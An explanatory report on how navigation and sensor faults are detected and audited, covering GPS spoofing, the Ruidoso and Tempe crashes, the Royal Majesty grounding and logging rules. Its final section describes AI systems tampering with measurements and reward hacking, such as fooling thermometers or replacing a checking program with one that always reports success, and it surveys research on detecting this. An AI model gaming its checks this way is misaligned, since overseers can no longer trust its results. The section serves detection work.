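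Pilots who hear other crews ask for the time or for headings over the radio have evidence that the fault lies outside their own aircraft. The European bulletin also recommends that crews watch the navigation computer's estimate of its own uncertainty. A sudden increase is useful evidence of a problem, but a low estimate offers little reassurance because the computer may calculate it from the same false data.

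To confirm a suspected fault, crews compare the satellite position with ground radio beacons, the inertial system or landmarks outside. IATA advises them to check their location with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting. Crews also need a clock that does not rely on satellites. The new European radio phrases include a request for a time check, and the controller replies with the minutes and seconds.

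How crews exclude satellite input varies more between aircraft than any other step. The FAA's 2024 slide presentation *GPS Interference* warns that crews may be unable to identify or deselect a false signal. If they can deselect satellite input, doing so before they enter a known spoofing area keeps false corrections out of the inertial position. The crew then loses some precision and cannot use procedures that require satellites. EASA therefore refers crews to the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type.

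US guidance on reporting GPS interference is inconsistent. The FAA's pilot manual, in a 2024 copy, tells pilots not to report interference inside an announced military test area unless they need help. A later bulletin for aviation crews, the Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), says to report it to controllers immediately, and that controllers can ask for a test to stop if safety requires it. Fewer radio calls leave more room on a busy frequency, but crews who don't hear others report interference lose a clue that their own equipment is working.

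Crews need to take as much care in resuming use of satellite positions as in excluding them. The position may still be wrong when the signal returns, so they need to compare position, height and time with independent sources first. After suspected spoofing, the FAA guide favours approaches that use ground transmitters. Crews should also file a written report after landing.

### How well crews follow these steps

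Incident reports show that some crews fail to catch a false position in time. EASA describes aircraft that turned without a command from the crew or departed from their clearances. Some pilots climbed steeply in response to false terrain warnings without first coordinating with controllers. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false terrain warning may get less warning of another aircraft above.

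In September 2023, the crew of an Embraer business jet told OPSGROUP, a service where pilots share safety information, that they noticed a problem only when the autopilot began turning left and right. They asked controllers for headings and learned that they had nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission. Such accounts show ways crews can fail, but not how often they do.

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), organised by OPSGROUP, surveyed nearly 2,000 flight crew members, and about 70 per cent rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme. People who had experienced spoofing may have been more likely to respond, and these ratings do not measure how quickly a pilot would notice a false position.

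*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) offers more direct evidence about how pilots react, although it did not test false satellite positions. In a simulator, 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots faced attacks on a collision-avoidance system, a ground-proximity warning and a landing aid. The pilots abandoned approaches, made avoidance manoeuvres and diverted. In 38 per cent of cases, they switched off the affected safety system, which can be sensible during an attack but also removes protection from real hazards.

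### False terrain warnings and trust

Pilots train to respond to a terrain warning at once, because there may be no time to investigate. Repeated false warnings weaken that habit, and IFALPA warns that a pilot who has received a false warning may later disregard a real one. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces the FAA guide's list of effects on pilots, which also includes mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

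When most terrain warnings are false, flight crews have an incentive to ignore them. If one flight in 200 through an affected area received a false warning and one in a million received a true one, only about one warning in 5,000 would be real. But that average combines flights in cruise with flights near the ground, and both the odds that a warning is real and the consequences of ignoring it differ greatly between the two.

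Pilots can often tell from their altitude whether a terrain warning is false. No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so a warning at 35,000 feet must be false if the pressure altimeters are right. At lower levels, pilots can compare their altitude with the minimum safe altitude, which clears all terrain across a wide area, so they need to know only roughly where they are. If a warning sounds below that altitude at night, the crew has little choice but to climb.

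The evidence that pilots obey false warnings is much better than the evidence that they ignore true ones. Crews report an unexpected climb and controllers see it, but a two-second hesitation before responding to a real warning may go unreported. False warnings could plausibly lead pilots to ignore real ones or respond to them more slowly, which would be consistent with the cry-wolf effect in alarm experiments, but nobody has measured the size of this effect in airline cockpits.

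### The accident near Ruidoso

On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS. It was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient, and the two pilots and two flight nurses on board died. The timeline in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) shows that the crew knew they had lost GPS.

About eight minutes after take-off, a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot said they were correcting it, reported the loss of GPS and asked for a heading. The pilot then requested an approach that depends on satellite navigation, but soon switched to one that uses ground transmitters. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one crew using conventional navigation had difficulty identifying a ground beacon and needed more help.

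The controller asked for the jamming to stop, and the aircraft's broadcasts returned to normal about seven minutes after the pilot's report. The crew then said they could see Ruidoso from about 31 miles away and accepted a visual approach. At about 00:10, a supervisor told the military that jamming could resume. The aircraft descended towards the airport, which was on the other side of the Capitan Mountains, and crashed shortly after 00:15 at an elevation of about 9,950 feet.

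The night was clear but moonless. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* quotes an expert who asked why a crew able to see the runway would hit the mountain. On such a night, pilots may see a town's lights without seeing dark terrain ahead, but the preliminary report does not establish that this happened or say whether the terrain warning was working.

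Other facts make the role of jamming less clear. The crew's briefing included a notice of the planned interference. The automatic weather station at Ruidoso was out of service, and neither instrument approach was permitted without a local altimeter setting. A separate satellite tracker on the aircraft reported positions throughout the flight, so the interference did not affect every receiver equally.

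The NTSB's report was still preliminary in late August 2026 and gave no cause. The Department of the Interior wrote that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, but not that it caused the crash. Once the crew accepted a visual approach, their safety depended on knowing where the mountains were, whether or not the satellite signal returned.

### What ships' officers can compare

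A ship's officer usually has more time than a pilot to check a doubtful position. In a minute, a ship at 15 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile, while an airliner at 450 knots covers 7.5. Near land, the officer can also measure the distance to a headland by radar, take compass bearings of two lighthouses or compare the water's depth with the chart. If the satellite position puts a headland 8 miles away but radar shows it at 5, there is an error of about 3 miles somewhere.

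Radar and depth checks are weaker in the open ocean, where radar may find no land and the depth may vary little. They also fail if the officer uses the satellite position to interpret the radar. This happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board.

The cause was a broken connection, not interference. According to the US investigators' 1997 report, the GPS antenna cable came loose about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver began estimating the position from the ship's compass and speed log, and marked the change with small letters on its display and a brief alarm. Wind and current then carried the ship sideways. When it grounded more than 33 hours later, it was about 17 miles from the displayed position.

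The error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour, or 2 miles in a four-hour watch. The autopilot compared the satellite receiver's position with its own estimate, but both now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The officers could have exposed the error by checking the position against an independent radio navigation receiver on the bridge, but they did not. The depth alarm could not warn them in time because its limit was set to zero.

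The officers used radar and looked outside, but they gave too little weight to evidence independent of the satellite position. One saw a radar target about where he expected a buoy and accepted it as that buoy, although it was probably another one that marked a wreck. His successor didn't see the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it, because the satellite display showed the ship on course. Lookouts later reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead.

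In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas showed that deliberate false signals could mislead a ship's crew. With the owner's permission, they sent false satellite signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, which changed the position its receiver reported. No alarm sounded on the bridge. The yacht appeared to be drifting from its planned route, so the crew steered to correct it. This took the yacht off the route while the chart showed it returning. A radar fix on land could have exposed the error, but no land was within range.

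The container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea in May 2025, may be a recent example of the same problem. Ship-tracking companies such as Windward attributed the grounding to satellite interference because the ship's broadcast positions had jumped about. That attribution has weaker support than the findings on the *Royal Majesty*, which drew on interviews with the officers and tests of the equipment. Broadcast positions can show that a ship was transmitting false data, but not what its officers saw on the radar or whether they compared the radar with the chart.

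## How operators and investigators audit recorded sensor data

The *MSC Antonia*'s voyage data recorder may hold information that its broadcast positions don't include. Large ships carry these recorders, and one installed since July 2014 must keep at least 30 days of data, including the radar picture as it appeared on the bridge. An investigator can spend a week studying one minute of data that the officers had to interpret in real time. They can also examine inputs that no display showed, and compare that minute with thousands of others.

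Comparing many runs can expose faults that no single crew would recognise. Suppose an altimeter error occurs on one flight in 200. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year meets it about twice, probably on different aircraft, and may dismiss it. An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly four times a day makes 146,000 flights a year and records the error about 730 times. If nearly all of those 730 flights used the same software version, engineers can start by checking that version. But a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy flights would add about 1,450 false alarms, so about two out of three flagged flights would be healthy.

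### What the log must hold

Investigators can use only what the designers chose to record. The table lists the items an audit log needs and what an investigator can't establish without each one.

| Recorded item | What its absence leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| Raw readings, stamped with the time of measurement on a common clock | Which sensor was wrong, and which went wrong first |
| Health flags, which give each sensor's own assessment of its condition | Whether the system used data that a sensor had marked as bad |
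| Residuals | How long an error grew before it reached the gate's limit |
| Rejected measurements | Whether the system dropped a good sensor |
| Weights | How far each sensor moved the estimate |
| Software version and settings | Which rules to use in a replay |
| Fused output | What the autopilot and other functions acted on |
| The operator's display and alerts | What the operator could have known |
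| The operator's actions | Whether and when the operator responded |

Some systems keep only the fused output, which makes it impossible to work back to the cause, because many pairs of readings give the same fused height. An investigator who also has the weights and one of two readings can recover the other. If the weights are 0.8 for altimeter A and 0.2 for altimeter B, the fused height is 1,060 m and A read 1,000 m, then:

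B = (1,060 − 0.8 × 1,000) ÷ 0.2 = 1,300 m

Even then, rounding the fused height to the nearest metre leaves B uncertain by 2.5 m either way. A Kalman filter's estimate also depends on all earlier readings, so the investigator would need those too.

Clock errors can make logs show faults that never happened. If an aircraft climbs at 15 m per second and the clocks of two altimeters differ by two seconds, their logs will show a gap of 30 m even though both readings were correct. Slow sampling can also hide real faults. A recorder that stores one value a second has a one-in-five chance of catching a spike that lasts 0.2 seconds. If spikes like those that upset Qantas flight 72 were that short, the recorder would miss most of them.

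Storing every height reading takes almost no space, but eleven cameras that each produce ten uncompressed two-megapixel colour images a second would fill about 2.4 terabytes an hour. Designers therefore often keep the full data only for the period around an event such as hard braking. This helps investigators study sudden failures, but a slow drift may never trigger the recording.

### Replaying the record without each sensor in turn

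Investigators who have the raw readings can rerun the fusion software, leaving out one sensor at a time. Suppose three altimeters, each with a standard deviation of 10 m, read 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 m. To apply the 99 per cent gate to two of these altimeters, investigators square the difference between their readings, divide it by 200 and accept any result below 6.63.

| Altimeter left out | Remaining readings | Gap | Gap² ÷ 200 |
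|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,004 and 1,060 m | 56 m | 15.7 |
| Second | 1,000 and 1,060 m | 60 m | 18.0 |
| Third | 1,000 and 1,004 m | 4 m | 0.08 |

The remaining altimeters agree only when the third is left out, which also lowers the average from 1,021 m to 1,002 m. Investigators can repeat the calculation throughout the flight data to find out when the third altimeter began to differ and what else changed then.

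Suppose instead that the aircraft was at 1,060 m and a blockage in a shared air line made the first two altimeters read about 60 m too low. The readings are the same as before, so the replay gives the same table and identifies the third altimeter as faulty, although it was the only correct one. More computing time can't fix this, because nothing in the three readings distinguishes the two cases.

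Investigators need a reference that the suspected cause of the error could not have affected. If the aircraft was over a lake whose surface is 400 m above sea level and its radio altimeter read 658 m, the aircraft was about 1,058 m above sea level, so the third altimeter was right. Investigators may also have better references than the crew had during the flight. For example, every altimeter should show the runway's known elevation at touchdown, so a fault that lasts until landing shows up in the record.

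A different measurement can also show whether a strange reading comes from a bad sensor or a real event. For example, the level in a water tank can be used to check a strange reading from its inflow meter. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats the two possibilities as different interventions on a causal graph, a map of how quantities affect one another. The test requires a correct graph and a record of the quantities further downstream in it.

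### What a signed record proves

Investigators also have to know that nobody has altered the log. A recorder can reduce each entry to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone changes a single digit. It can then sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If each entry also includes the hash of the one before, and someone removes an entry from the middle of the log, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it.

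A valid signature proves that the entry came from a device with that key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the reading was true. A broken altimeter that reads 1,300 m at a height of 1,000 m still produces a validly signed record of 1,300 m. A satellite receiver that has accepted a false position and time will sign both. If the system signs only the fused output, auditors also cannot use the signature to check what happened to the readings before fusion.

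### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The NTSB used Uber's logs to reconstruct how the system had interpreted the sensor data.

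According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system combined data from the lidar, radars and cameras to classify each object. It then predicted each object's path from its class and earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time an object's class changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions.

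| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
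| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing. A person walking at a typical pace of 1.4 m per second covers about 4 m, roughly the width of a lane on that road, between the first detection and the first bicycle label.

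When the system finally predicted a collision, preventing it would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such cases to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During the delay, the system was to check the hazard or the safety driver was to take over, but the driver received no alert when it began. One second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

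The tablet beside the safety driver showed the route and the car's movement, but the changing classifications, predicted paths and suppressed braking appeared only in the logs. Nobody could have followed all those changes while supervising a car at 45 mph, but a single alert that the system kept changing its classification might have been useful. The labels began to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was a little over 70 m away. At 20 m per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 m before braking. Police estimated that the car could slow at 0.92 g there, which would stop it in another 22 m, so an alert when the labels began to alternate would have left enough room to stop.

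An alert for alternating object labels would help only if it were rare. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so engineers with recordings of those trips could have counted how often the labels alternated for harmless objects, which operators supervising live could not have done.

The safety driver could have seen the pedestrian without a display. Four days after the crash, police recreated the conditions at the same time of night, and an officer in the car saw a person in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 m) before the impact point. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency.

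Several records supported the finding about the phone. The safety driver told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes before it. A streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

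Other recordings needed more caution. Investigators who went to the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video from the front of the car, where the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The video is therefore not a reliable guide to what the driver could see or whether the driver had time to stop. Because of a communication delay, investigators also could not tell from the log whether, in the last fraction of a second, the planned slowdown began before the driver took the wheel. Volvo's control modules had recorded much of the same data on the car's movement as the log, and the NTSB found the two sources consistent.

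Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. This supports the diagnosis, since the new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. But Uber had made other changes too, and its engineers knew which accident the software had to prevent. Replaying one crash also can't measure how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms when it resumed tests, but the cars in those tests drove at no more than 25 mph.

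Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is weaker evidence than a replay of the recorded sensor data.

Before the crash, Uber's managers could check for distracted driving by watching recordings from the cameras inside its cars, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule against phones. But they rarely checked unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times.

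### Rules on recording and oversight

Aviation has the oldest recording requirements. International standards require an airliner's flight data recorder to keep the last 25 hours of data. US rules require airliners built after 19 August 2002 to record 88 kinds of data, including the angle of attack if the aircraft measures it, but not the residuals or weights inside the flight computers. Cockpit voice recorders traditionally kept two hours of sound or less. If a crew lands safely and reports a problem later, a two-hour recorder may already have overwritten the conversation. International standards raised the minimum to 25 hours for large aircraft that enter service from January 2022, and a US law of May 2024 requires airlines to fit 25-hour recorders to existing aircraft by 2030.

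UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021 in the countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's help. The car must record its software version and when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, detected a collision or suffered a severe failure. A log that met only these requirements would show when the Tempe car's system was on and when the driver intervened, but not the changing labels that explained why the car failed to brake.

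The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it does not generally list which readings or weights to keep. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also mentions automation bias.

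Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as AI that protects the safety of water and electricity supplies, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The Act exempts military systems and leaves aircraft, cars and ships mainly to their own safety laws. Article 12 may therefore give a power-plant operator a right to a usable log, but it probably won't give one to a pilot or a watch officer.

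### Automated audits of robot data

People can't watch every hour of a large collection of recordings, so researchers have begun to automate the first pass. In *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) look for recordings in which a robot does one task properly but the label names another. For example, the robot may pick up a bottle while the label reads "Place bottle in box". Ordinary quality checks pass such a recording because no movement failed, but a robot trained on it learns the wrong meaning of the instruction.

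Their program examines each source of data separately, such as the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's record of its own joints. For each source, it finds the 30 most similar recordings and checks their labels. It also compares the recording with the average for each task. From both it calculates a probability for every possible task. The source then receives a reliability score between 0 and 1:

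reliability = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities ÷ largest possible entropy)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With four possible tasks, a source that assigns 25 per cent to each gets a weight of 0 and has no influence. A source that assigns 97 per cent to one task and 1 per cent to each of the others gets a weight of 0.88. The program combines the sources using these weights and flags the recording if the most probable task differs from the label.

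Holk and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30 per cent of the recordings in several collections. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On one simulated collection the program scored 99.0 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent for a method that matches video to text. On 2,980 recordings from a real robot it scored 99.9 per cent, and it proposed the right replacement for 97.9 per cent of the wrong labels it caught. In a tenth of the 2,980 recordings, part of the scene was missing because the person controlling the robot had neglected the head camera.

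The errors were artificial, and the method assumes that most labels are right. If everyone in a laboratory had mislabelled the same task, the most similar recordings would carry the same wrong label. The program is also designed to find wrong labels rather than faulty sensors. If no source can identify the task in a recording, it may be worth checking for a blocked camera. But the score measures how decisive a source is, so a camera that sends a clear image from the wrong moment could get a high score.

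### Measurement tampering

All these audits assume that the system being audited has no influence on the evidence. Suppose a company trains an AI system to cool a server room and rewards it for low readings on three thermometers. The system could learn to blow cold air directly at the thermometers. All three would then read 20 °C in a room at 30 °C, and leaving out each one in turn would not reveal the error.

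Researchers call this measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an AI system manipulating several measurements to make it look as if it has achieved a good result when it has not. As with a common-cause fault, the indicators agree but are all wrong. However, training favours whatever raises the readings, so errors from tampering will tend to fall where nobody checks.

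Roger and colleagues built four sets of text examples to test whether software could detect tampering with measurements. In the simplest set, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and later lines of code may steal it. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one, and print the word "Diamond". In one tampered example, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock and some altered code make all three checks pass.

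The detectors had to separate these cases from those in which the diamond was still there, given the right answers only for simpler examples in which tampering never occurred. One method used failed tampering, since someone has probably interfered if two checks pass and the third does not. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the patterns that such cases produce inside a language model, then looked for similar patterns in cases where every check passed.

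On most of the four sets, the best methods did better than simple baselines but worse than a detector trained on the right answers. On the fourth set, which used tests of computer code, none of the new methods helped much. A function meant to add two numbers that instead doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and it leaves a detector no failed attempt to learn from. Roger and colleagues also created the tampering themselves, and their detectors used language models that are small by current standards.

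More recent work mostly uses language models to read the record of what an AI system did. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking, a broader term for earning a high score without doing the intended task. It tested six models as detectors on about 5,000 examples, and the best reached an AUROC of 96.2 per cent. Four of the models correctly classified 98 to 100 per cent of the examples in the reward tampering category, which includes replacing a checking program with one that always reports success.

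The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on records in which an AI system had used tools over many steps, mainly because the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Those records most resemble an operational log, although Quan and colleagues caution that they also differed from the rest in length, task and how people had checked the labels. The tests left out records longer than 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), and a log of a whole shift could be far longer.

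An overall verdict on a long log is also of limited use if nobody can find the entry that justifies it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) therefore tests whether a detector can identify the exact commands an AI research agent used to subvert a measurement. It argues that reviewers need the full sequence of actions to distinguish tampering from honest work, because both can earn the same final score.

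The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied this kind of review to its own tests of AI models. NIST (2025) warns that when a model exploits a loophole, a test may not measure what its designers think it does. In NIST's tool, three AI models read each record, cite the relevant messages and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. NIST reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. The three models may all miss the same problem, just as sensors with a common-cause fault can all fail together, so a person still needs to check a sample of the records that the models did not flag.
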